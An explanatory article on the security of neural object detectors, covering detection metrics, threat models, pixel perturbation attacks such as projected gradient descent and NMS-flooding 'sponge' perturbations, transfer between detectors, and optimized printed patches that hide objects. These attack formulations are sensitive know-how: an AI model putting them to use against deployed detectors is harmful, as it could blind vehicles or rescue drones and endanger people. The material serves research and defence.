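# Security and trust for object detection and classification systems

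## What object detectors do, and what security, safety and trust mean for them

An object detector is a model, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to brake for pedestrians, rescue teams fly them on drones to look for missing people, and surveillance systems use them to find people and vehicles in video. Doubts about relying on such networks go back to 2013. That year, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a model answer wrongly. Researchers have since attacked detectors through pixels, printed patterns, sensors and training data. They have also proposed grounds for trusting detectors, including tests under attack,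 mathematical guarantees, checks during operation and documented safety arguments. The value of each depends on which attacker it assumes and which part of the system it covers.

### From an image to a list of boxes

An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, while an object detector has to locate and classify each object without being given the number of objects in advance. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the correct answer for an image with J objects as J rows of five numbers: two for the position of the box, two for its height and width, and one for the object's class. J can vary a lot between images. In COCO, the collection of everyday photographs on which researchers usually compare detectors, an image contains seven labelled objects on average, and one training image contains 63.

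*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current object detector. Given a photograph of a street crossing with two pedestrians, YOLO26 turns the pixels into grids of features, coarser than the image, and predicts a candidate box at every grid position. Each of the 8,400 candidates has four numbers for the box and one score per class. Nearly all of them lie on road, sky or walls and score close to zero, so a confidence threshold of, say, 0.25 removes them.

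The remaining boxes form clusters because several neighbouring grid positions respond to the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, then repeats the process with the next highest-scoring box that remains. Suppose the first pedestrian has boxes with scores 0.91, 0.84 and 0.40, and the second has boxes with scores 0.77 and 0.52. NMS keeps the 0.91 and 0.77 boxes and deletes the other three, leaving one box per pedestrian. Even without an attacker, NMS reduces two people to one detection if they walk so close together that their boxes overlap by more than the limit.

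YOLO26 also has an output branch that learns to give each object exactly one box, so it needs no NMS. This branch returns at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues make it the default, although the older kind of branch, which uses NMS, is typically slightly more accurate. The choice affects security because NMS takes longer the more boxes it receives, so an attacker can slow the machine down by flooding it with boxes. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the model, reports that the NMS-free design runs in constant time however many objects the image contains.

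YOLO is a one-stage detector, which means it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as the one in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), first propose regions that probably contain an object (typically 300, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016)) and then classify and adjust each region. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, from which transformer detectors descend. DETR has a fixed number of learned slots, each of which outputs one object or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so duplicates rarely arise and NMS becomes unnecessary. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of convention, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues,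 2026) classifies DETR as one-stage.

### When a box counts as correct

A predicted box rarely matches the true box exactly, so an evaluator has to decide whether it is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

If a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the side, the two overlap by 75 × 200 = 15,000 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 15,000/25,000 = 0.6, and the prediction counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. With a 40-pixel shift, the IoU falls to 12,000/28,000 = 0.43, and the prediction counts as a miss. A sideways shift always reaches the 0.5 threshold at a third of the object's width. Distant objects therefore leave very little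 room for error. The limit is 33 pixels for this pedestrian but only 4 for a person who appears 12 pixels wide in a drone image.

Evaluators match each real object to at most one prediction. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a reconnaissance robot, states this rule explicitly. Unmatched predictions are false positives, and unmatched real objects are false negatives. A box that is 40 pixels off, too far to match the pedestrian it was meant to mark, therefore counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative, even though a car that braked for it would probably have done the right thing.

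Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold. For example, a test set contains four pedestrians, and the detector returns four boxes with confidences of 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (wrong) and 0.60 (correct), missing the fourth pedestrian. With the threshold at 0.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, both are 0.75. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. In this example, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

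The mean of AP over all classes is usually called mAP, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions differ, and they use the term for an average over IoU thresholds. The COCO score averages over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box that was 25 pixels off passes only three of these thresholds. This is why good scores look low, and a score of 60 does not mean that the detector overlooks four objects in ten. YOLO26 reaches 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO, depending on model size. In late 2025, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues reported in *RF-DETR* what they believed to be the first real-time detector above 60.

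Object detectors have no equivalent of a classifier's "99% accurate" score. Calculating that figure requires a count of true negatives, and Nagao and Machida (2026) note in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that it is hard to define how many non-objects a detector correctly left unboxed.

AP has two further limits that matter for trust. It summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a deployed machine runs at only one. In the example above, a car with an AP of 0.69 could miss half the pedestrians or a quarter of them, depending on the threshold. AP also counts all objects alike. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise argues that overlap measures in general treat many kinds of error similarly and may not reflect how dangerous a given error is. Some researchers have built measures that weight objects by distance, collision risk or time to collision.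 These are an improvement, but they still evaluate only perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which proposes one such measure, states that a good score does not guarantee the safety of the system.

### Robustness, safety, security and trust

Robustness means that the output stays stable over a specified set of changes to the input. A robustness claim must specify the set because a detector can be robust to every change of up to two brightness levels per pixel and still fail in rain. The claim must also define "stable", for instance that every pedestrian who had a correct box before the change still has one with the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5.

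Safety means that no unacceptable harm results, whatever the cause. It is a property of the whole machine in use, as *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) also defines it. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the miss can kill unless something else, such as a radar, stops the car. The definition is limited to unacceptable harm because nobody can reduce the risk to zero. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) calls zero risk absolute safety and considers it unreachable in safety-critical work, where the realistic aim is to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

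Security means that the system keeps working correctly when someone deliberately chooses its input or, more broadly, tampers with the training data or the model. This differs from reliability in bad weather because an attacker with a computer can search through millions of patterns for one that makes a detector fail. Average performance over many ordinary days is therefore decent evidence for safety but poor evidence for security, which depends on the worst case an attacker can cause.

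Trust here means reliance that the evidence justifies. It is different from an operator's feeling that a system works, and from the detector's confidence score, since attacked images often produce wrong answers with high scores. Trust is also specific to a task, because evidence that justifies relying on a detector to count cars may not justify relying on it to stop a car.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) observes that the literature often uses "robustness" and "safety" interchangeably. For example, a paper may report a "maximum safety radius" when it has measured how large a change to its input a network withstands. That radius measures robustness, not whether a vehicle using the network would brake for a pedestrian. The survey also cites a more useful distinction from a German standards document, which treats robustness against designed changes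 as a security concern and robustness against natural changes as a safety issue.

A detector can have a high average precision (AP) and still miss anyone who carries a particular printed pattern. The AP is sound evidence of accuracy on images like those in the test set, but no test image contains the pattern, so the score would be the same without the weakness. The detector may well be robust to rain and noise, but it is insecure because anyone who can print the pattern can defeat it. Whether the machine using the detector is safe depends on where it works. In a fenced warehouse, where no one has a reason to hide from a forklift, an engineer might accept the risk. On a public road, safety includes protection against harm caused by malice and pranks, so the same detector would need another safeguard.

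A pattern can also defeat a detector when nobody designed it to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing which makes pedestrians stand out to human drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking systems. This is a safety failure when the system misses a roadworker in such clothing and a security failure when someone wears it to cause a crash, even though the image is the same in both cases.

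The second case is a detector that resists every known attack but misses pedestrians at dusk. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested a two-stage detector, a one-stage detector and a transformer on two sets of artificially darkened aerial search-and-rescue photographs. They fixed each confidence threshold beforehand on clean images, as a rescue team would have to. At the strongest setting, which they describe as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness, the sensor gets about a twentieth of the original light. Recall there was exactly zero for all three detectors on both sets. Results were similar on 300 real night images from drones, where the detectors' output covered 2 of the 759 people.

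Aerial photographs are probably close to the worst case, because the people in them are small. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026), a conventional camera detector found 38% of persons in low light, but only 3% of those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The loss is milder still on city streets. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) report night-time miss rates of 19 to 20% for detectors trained on daytime images, against 14 to 16% after training on real night images. (Their miss rate is an average over several levels of false alarms, so it is not exactly comparable with recall.) Crash records show an effect on the whole car's performance. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) found 27% fewer pedestrian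 crashes across all light conditions for cars with automatic pedestrian braking, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

So the dusk detector is not robust to low light, and a car that depends on it alone is unsafe after sunset. It is not secure either, because a burglar who waits for dusk is choosing the detector's input, just like one who prints a pattern. It "resists every known attack" only because the list of known attacks omits waiting for dusk. The failure is also hard to notice because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, an operator can spot a misplaced box, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether or not the ground is empty.

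### Describing an attacker

The burglar example shows why a security claim needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a detector, the attacker's goals correspond to different parts of the pipeline.

| Goal | What has to happen in the pipeline | What the machine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | All candidates on a real object fall below the confidence threshold | A list without the pedestrian |
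| Fabricate | At least one candidate on the background rises above the threshold | A pedestrian who is not there |
| Mislabel | The score of a wrong class overtakes that of the right one | A stop sign listed as a speed limit |
| Shift a box | The coordinates move, or a badly placed box outscores a good one and NMS deletes the good one | A car in the wrong lane |
| Slow the system | A great many candidates pass the threshold and reach NMS | A correct or incorrect list, too late |

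The first four goals violate what security engineers call integrity, and slowing the system violates availability. NIST lists a third kind of violation, privacy, which covers stealing the model or extracting its training data. Such theft doesn't change the list of boxes the detector outputs, but an attacker can use a stolen model to practise other attacks.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit images and read the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the learned weights. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies studying white-box attacks mainly as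 a worst-case test. This may understate the white-box threat to detectors. Ultralytics publishes the code and weights of YOLO26, so if a company deploys the model unchanged, attackers know nearly everything about it. If the company retrains the model on its own images, the attack becomes grey-box, but the attacker can still use the published model as a close stand-in. An attack that works on the stand-in may also work on the target, which is called transfer.

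Attackers differ in what they can access as well as in what they know. An attacker who alters pixels changes the image after the camera has recorded it, which requires access to the data stream. An attacker who can only alter the scene puts a sticker, a garment or an object in front of the camera and has to cope with changes in distance, angle and light. An attacker can also target the sensor. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack in which flickering LEDs exploit the camera's line-by-line readout to produce stripes across a traffic sign in the recording that people at the roadside do not see. Finally, an attacker may gain access to the training data, or to the model's weights or source code, long before the system goes into service.

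These combinations of knowledge and access occur in practice, and they differ widely. Someone with downloaded weights and a colour printer has white-box knowledge of the model but can alter only the scene. A dishonest supplier of labelled images can alter the training data but may never see the finished model. Showing that a detector withstands one of these attackers gives little evidence that it withstands the other.

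Winter and colleagues point out that an attack on a classifier either changes the answer or does not, while an attack on a detector can succeed in several ways. A typical COCO image has seven objects. The detector can miss, mislabel or misplace each of them, report any number of objects that aren't there, or return its results late. A single score doesn't show which of these failures occurred, so Winter and colleagues add two measures to mAP. The first is AP with all classes merged into one, which drops when the detector misses objects or reports nonexistent ones but is unaffected by wrong labels. The second is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly, which drops when labels change.

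The variety also makes published attack results hard to compare, because papers define "success rate" differently. One of the attacks that Winter and colleagues examine counts as successful when the victim object gets the intended wrong label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. The paper behind another uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and adds a confidence threshold that varies by detector. Results also depend on whether predictions are scored by image or by object. Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors and an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Both detectors fail when scored by image, but when scored by object, at least one detector is right on two of the three.

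Although detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers, NIST regards evading a detector as harder than fooling a classifier, because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes at once. For example, the NMS branch of YOLO26 learns from up to ten candidate boxes per object during training, so several boxes may respond to one pedestrian. To make the pedestrian disappear, an attacker must push the scores of all these boxes below the detection threshold, whereas creating a phantom object requires raising only one of thousands of candidates above it. This suggests that phantoms should be easier to cause than disappearances, but it doesn't account for how hard each score is to change.

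## Attacks that alter the pixels of an image

An attacker with access to the data stream between camera and detector, for example through a hacked video link, controls every pixel separately. This attacker's problem is easy to write down. Let x be the image, y the correct list of boxes and θ the detector's weights. L is the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the output departs from y. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

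max L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 (often written 8/255 or 0.031) lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8. The attacker changes the image to raise the loss and leaves the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead maximizes L(x + δ, θ, y) − L(x + δ, θ, y_target), which moves the output away from the truth and towards the chosen list.

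### The parts of the loss

A detector's loss usually has three terms. The classification term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class, so a pedestrian adds 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The localization term grows with the distance between the predicted and true box coordinates. The objectness term measures errors in a separate score for whether a candidate box contains any object.

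To hide a pedestrian, the attacker raises the objectness term on the candidates that cover the pedestrian, which pushes their scores towards zero. Raising the same term on candidates over empty road pushes their scores up, so the detector reports an object that is not there. Some detectors, including YOLO26 and DETR, have no separate objectness score, so the attacker targets the class scores instead. A mislabelling attack lowers the classification term computed for the wrong label, and an attack that shifts boxes raises the localization term. Many attacks raise the whole loss and accept whatever errors result, which Winter and colleagues call random output. None of the three terms measures computing time, so an attacker who wants to slow the detector has to write a new loss.

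### Searching with gradients

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how a slight change in each colour value affects the loss. For small changes, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each value's gradient times its change. Since no change may exceed ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. A 640 by 480 photograph has 921,600 colour values, so even tiny effects can add up to a large rise in the loss.

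This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. Its estimate becomes inaccurate as the image changes, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, clipping any value that falls outside the budget. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) adapted both methods to DETR using only the class labels, and found that DETR was vulnerable even to these basic attacks.

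The damage depends much more on the direction of the changes than on their size. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR in ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which lowered its COCO score from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise with the same budget lowered the score only to 39.9. A detector's tolerance of camera noise is therefore almost no evidence that it would withstand an attack.

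### Flooding non-maximum suppression

The Daedalus attack exploits the rule that NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring one. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it raises the confidence of the candidate boxes and shrinks them until they hardly overlap, so NMS keeps them and the output fills with false detections. Daedalus has to compute a new perturbation for every image, which takes more than 600 passes through the model and at least a minute, so it is too slow for live video.

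In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) instead tried to increase the detector's running time. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. Their loss has three parts. The first raises the score of each rejected candidate only up to the confidence threshold, so that the optimization focuses on candidates still below it. The second shrinks the boxes, and the third preserves the boxes that the detector found in the clean image, so that the attack is harder to notice.

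If no boxes overlap, NMS keeps one box per round and compares it with all the remaining boxes. Shapira and colleagues call the complexity factorial, but the procedure they describe takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, which is quadratic. That is 3,160 comparisons for the 80 candidates in a typical clean driving image and about 184 million for the 19,200 candidates that their strongest setting produced. The measured time rose much less, from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, presumably because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once.

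The attack cannot both maximize delay and stay inconspicuous. A milder setting sent 9,000 candidates to NMS, lengthened total processing time by 45% and preserved 77% of the original detections. In a video test, the strongest setting cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second, but it had preserved only 18% of the detections in still images. Whether 16 frames per second is dangerous depends on the machine. Nguyen and colleagues cite a minimum of 10 for monitoring traffic, although a slower on-board computer would have a lower frame rate even before the attack.

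A perturbation built on YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but it left them with only 10% and 5% of their original detections, respectively. An evaluator who measured only time would have missed that the attack hid most of the objects. Training the perturbation on all three models slowed all three. Shapira and colleagues considered limiting the processing time or the number of candidates, but the first limit interrupts detection and the second may discard real objects. Detectors without NMS, such as DETR and the default version of YOLO26, don't have this weakness, though an attacker can still make them report objects that are not there.

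### Four attacks on seven detectors

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues, mostly from the French research institute CEA, published the most useful comparison of such attacks, because it runs them under the same conditions. They tested CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges against seven detectors trained on COCO, using VOC2007, an older collection of photographs, and an IoU threshold of 0.5. CAA and EBAD are mislabelling attacks that build a perturbation on several models at once. CAA also changes the labels of neighbouring objects to keep the scene plausible, while EBAD repeatedly queries a victim model and adjusts the perturbation according to its loss. OSFD distorts the internal features on which detection depends and produces random output. The benchmark has no hiding attack, because no recent one had public code, so it omits the failure that matters most when a car has to brake.

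Attack success rate could not serve as the common measure because its definition varies between papers. For DPAttack, a hiding attack, an image is a success only if every box in it disappears, so hiding nine out of ten pedestrians would count as a failure. Winter and colleagues instead used mAP, a class-merged AP they call APloc, and the share of objects found and correctly labelled, which they call the classification success ratio (CSR). For each object, CSR considers only the most confident box among those that overlap it sufficiently. Hiding objects lowers CSR too, because a hidden object has no correct label, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localization failures.

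Using the measures together shows how the attacks differ. EBAD lowered the APloc of YOLOv3 from 79.6 to 64.1 and its CSR from 85.8 to 42.0, so the detector still found most objects but mislabelled many of them. Under OSFD, CSR fell to 25.6 and APloc to 5.2. A quarter of the objects still had a correctly labelled box, and the much lower APloc suggests that the detector also produced many confident false boxes. Phantom Sponges lowered mAP by only 16%, but mAP is a poor measure of an attack meant mainly to slow the detector.

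mAP is the safer measure for comparing detectors here because FCOS and Mask R-CNN have identical published APloc and CSR figures in every column, which looks like a copying error. The table below gives the percentage by which OSFD lowered each detector's mAP. The backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Swin is a transformer, and the other backbones are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

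| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD built on YOLOv3 | OSFD built on Faster R-CNN | OSFD built on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7% | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
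| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

OSFD takes 44 seconds per image on the graphics card used, so an attacker could use it to alter a recording in advance but not a live camera feed. The choice of photographs may also exaggerate some results. Extra training on unattacked VOC2007 images raised YOLOv3's mAP against a mild setting of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, which Winter and colleagues attribute to the smaller gap between training and test images. Against OSFD, the same training raised mAP only from 6.6 to 8.3.

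### Transfer to transformers

Winter and colleagues conclude that the tested attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors like DINO, a descendant of DETR. This is right for CAA, EBAD and Phantom Sponges, none of which lowered DINO's mAP by as much as 5%, but it is too strong for OSFD.

Using a transformer evidently does not by itself protect a detector. DINO has both a transformer backbone and a DETR-like transformer that produces the boxes. DETR has only the box-producing transformer, and the Mask R-CNN in this benchmark has only the transformer backbone. OSFD built on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of both DETR and Mask R-CNN by more than 85%. DINO's mAP loss depended heavily on the attack's source model, ranging from 15% with Faster R-CNN to 40% with the Swin-based Mask R-CNN.

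A similar pattern holds for the four detectors that served only as targets. FCOS and DETR lost most to the attack built on Faster R-CNN, which shares their ResNet-50 backbone. YOLOX lost most to the attack built on another YOLO detector, and DINO to the one built on another detector with a Swin backbone. This suggests similarity between source and target matters, but the sources differ in more than their backbones, and DINO was also the most accurate of the seven detectors.

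Results from August 2026 suggest that DINO's resistance to transferred attacks comes more from its differences from the models used to build them than from inherent robustness. Jayasundara and colleagues built an attack on DETR and applied it to a version of DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones. DINO's COCO score fell from 49.2 to 12.2, a drop of 75%. Using Nazeri and colleagues' definition, the transfer rate is the 37.0 points DINO lost divided by the 41.1 points DETR lost, or 0.90. In earlier work, attacks built on substitute models only reduced the score of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to between 42 and 51.

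When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked that larger DINO directly, its score fell to 1.44. Their method targets the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information each part of the image draws from other parts, rather than maximizing the detector's loss. It picks out the parts that lie on detected objects and changes the pixels until those weights approach a useless pattern, such as equal attention to everything or a reversed order of importance. The detector then loses the objects even though the attack never uses its output. The strongest earlier attack, AFOG, from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), had left DINO at 7.3 with the same budget and number of steps. A score under attack is therefore only an upper limit on a detector's worst-case score, and the next attack may lower it. Even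 a version of DINO with over a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

The kind of similarity an attacker needs is less clear. Nazeri and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between variants of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN. In tests of EBAD, Nguyen and colleagues found that a shared ResNet-50 backbone generally helped attacks transfer but did not guarantee it. For example, an attack built on Faster R-CNN reduced RetinaNet's mAP by 19% but DETR's by only 7%. The direction of transfer can also matter. For printed patches, *AdvSerial* (2026) reports success rates of about 74% from a transformer detector to YOLO models and 16 to 62% the other way.

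The largest recent study of how attacks transfer between models concerns a different task, telling fake images from real ones. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target for each attack. One attack transferred best between models with the same backbone, and another between models that shared pretraining and training data. A low success rate from one source, or even a low average over many sources, could hide weaknesses that another source exposed. The same caution seems right for DINO. Its results against YOLOv3-based attacks are good evidence of how it would withstand an attacker who has only YOLOv3, but not one who downloads a close relative of DINO.

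Ordinary convolutional detectors can also resist transferred attacks while being vulnerable to direct ones. Of the seven detectors Nguyen and colleagues tested, a small version of YOLOv3 had the largest loss when EBAD attacked it directly, 43% of its mAP, but the smallest average loss, 4%, from attacks built on the other six.

### Detectors that also learn from text

GLIP and Grounding DINO are trained on images paired with text, so a user can describe in words what to look for. Nguyen and colleagues attacked them with EBAD perturbations built on four convolutional detectors, with a budget of 10/255. Faster R-CNN with a larger backbone than the one attacked lost 23% of its mAP, while the two versions of Grounding DINO lost 9% and 6%, and five versions of GLIP lost between 6% and 14%. Random noise alone lowered the mAP of these text-trained detectors by 2 to 4%, so the attack added only a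 few points in most cases. Losses were greater on small objects. The larger Grounding DINO lost 14% on objects of fewer than 32 by 32 pixels but 3% on those larger than 96 by 96, which is a problem for drone searches, where people appear small in the image.

Including GLIP among the source models did not help the attack much. Grounding DINO with the same type of backbone lost 8%, slightly less than when the sources were the four convolutional detectors. Choosing source models similar to the target is therefore not a reliable way to make this attack work.

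These figures are weak evidence that training on text makes a detector robust, because EBAD was a weak attack in this test. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it ten queries per image. DETR lost only 8% even when it was itself the source model, whereas the attention attack of Jayasundara and colleagues nearly eliminates DETR's detections with a smaller budget. GLIP's 15% loss under direct attack could likewise reflect a robust model or a poor attack. Jayasundara and colleagues tested eight transformer detectors but neither GLIP nor Grounding DINO, so it is unclear how these two would perform against a stronger attack.

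### What ε leaves out

A small ε is meant to keep people from noticing the change, but ‖δ‖∞ measures only the largest change to any colour value. It is 7 whether the attacker alters one value by seven levels or all 921,600 values by seven levels each. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 7 in the first case and 6,720 in the second.

Winter and colleagues compared these norms with LPIPS, which measures how far apart two images are in the internal features of an image-recognition network and tracks human judgements of similarity better than the norms do. OSFD had the lowest ‖δ‖∞ of all the attacks, at 7, but an LPIPS of 0.19. EBAD with ε = 10 had an LPIPS of 0.11, so the attack with the larger ε was less visible. This may be partly because EBAD does not change every pixel by the maximum amount. Nguyen and colleagues observed that its average change starts near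 the limit of 10 and falls to about 5 as the search continues. The L2 norm followed LPIPS more closely. Winter and colleagues' rough impression was that changes were hard to see below an LPIPS of 0.2 and obvious above 0.3, but visibility varied a good deal between images under the same attack.

The meaning of ε varies between papers. In EBAD it limits the final change, while in CAA it limits each step, so the total can be larger. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced a final ‖δ‖∞ of 7, and the 70 in Phantom Sponges is an L2 distance. Two results at ε = 10 may therefore concern quite different attackers. A stated ‖δ‖∞ limit on the final image still gives a useful, exact boundary, and formal proofs of robustness often cover the same set of images, but it doesn't establish whether a person would notice the change. Visibility may not matter if the images go straight from a car's camera to its computer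 without anyone seeing them.

### Attacks that break easily

The effect of some pixel attacks depends on how the image reaches the detector. AFOG resizes each image before perturbing it. When Winter and colleagues ran it against DETR with a generous budget of 30 levels, mAP fell from 80.3 to 13.2, but only to 66.6 when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. An attacker who can write into memory after the system resizes the image gets the larger drop, while one who can only submit a file may get something closer to the smaller drop. Jayasundara and colleagues follow AFOG's experimental set-up and report no test with resized images, so resizing may weaken their attack too.

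An attack can be much less effective against a different implementation of the same detector. TOG, an older method, reduced the mAP of the YOLOv3 implementation it was developed on from 78.7 to 1.9, but it reduced another implementation's mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5. Knowing that a company uses YOLOv3 is therefore much less useful to an attacker using TOG than having the company's weights.

Neither result shows that resizing or retraining is a dependable defence, because these attackers did not plan for either. Nguyen and colleagues describe a standard countermeasure for attackers, expectation over transformation, in which the attacker maximizes the average loss over many randomly altered copies of the image. An attacker who expects resizing can include it among the alterations.

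## Printed patches and camouflage in the physical world

An attacker who cannot reach the data stream between camera and detector has to change what the camera records. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern covering one region of the scene that the attacker has optimized to make a detector fail. An attack is physically realizable if it alters only objects in the scene and still works after the pattern is printed and recorded by a camera, whatever the distance, angle and lighting.

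A patch attacker can change only the pixels inside the patch, but can give them any colour a printer can produce, so ‖δ‖∞ can come close to 255. These limits are almost the reverse of those on a pixel attack with a small ε, which can change every colour value in the image but only by a few levels. A proof that a detector withstands every change of up to 8 levels therefore doesn't cover even one sticker, and provable defences against patches have to be designed for a different set of altered images.

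A patch can also be in plain view. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made theirs look like graffiti, which people expect to see on road signs and ignore. The patch has to be somewhat visible because a camera may not register a change of only a few intensity levels. The attacker also cannot adapt the patch to each image, as the Daedalus attack does, because the same printed sign has to work in every frame from the moment it comes into view.

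### Averaging over views

Let p be the patch and A(x, p, t) the photograph x with the patch pasted onto an object under a transformation t, which sets its size, angle and brightness. Let s be the highest score that the detector gives any box for that object. To hide the object, the attacker looks for the patch that solves

min E[s(A(x, p, t))] + λ · TV(p) over all printable p

E is the average over many photographs and many randomly drawn transformations, the same expectation over transformation that attackers use against resizing. Suppose one pattern lowers a stop sign's score to 0.05 from one viewpoint but leaves it at 0.9 from nine others, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.3 from all ten. The averages are 0.815 and 0.3, so the optimization selects the second pattern, although the first lowers the score further from its best viewpoint. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the second pattern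 hides the sign from all ten viewpoints and the first from only one.

Minimizing the highest score among the boxes on an object pushes down the scores of all of them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used this loss against YOLOv2, whose 361 grid cells each predict five boxes. They also moved the sign around the image during optimization, because different network weights process the sign when it shifts to another cell.

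TV stands for total variation, which adds up how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and λ sets its weight. Take a patch of 100 by 100 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If one half is black and the other white, only the boundary contributes, and the total is 100. A chessboard of single pixels has just as many black and white pixels, but its total is about 14,000. From far away, the camera blends neighbouring squares and records the chessboard as grey, while the two halves of the first patch remain visible. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes this colour mixing as a main reason patches weaken with distance.

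The smoothness term is less clearly useful in digital tests, where the patch is not printed. Bagley and colleagues found that it made a negligible difference to the patch's strength in these tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the term weakened their patch against Faster R-CNN, whose mAP under attack rose from 29 to 38, but hardly changed the results on two other detectors.

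An attack that works on average can also fail from a particular view, and the attacker can only average over conditions that someone thought to include. For this reason, Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light.

### The 2017 dispute over self-driving cars

In July 2017, before anyone had shown such a pattern working against a detector, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that makers of self-driving cars might not need to worry. They reasoned that a camera on a moving car captures a sign from many distances and angles, and that a perturbation works from only some of them. The car can combine these views, for instance by a rolling majority vote over recent frames, so a few wrong frames will not change the result, especially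 as the vote would start with distant frames in which the attack is weak.

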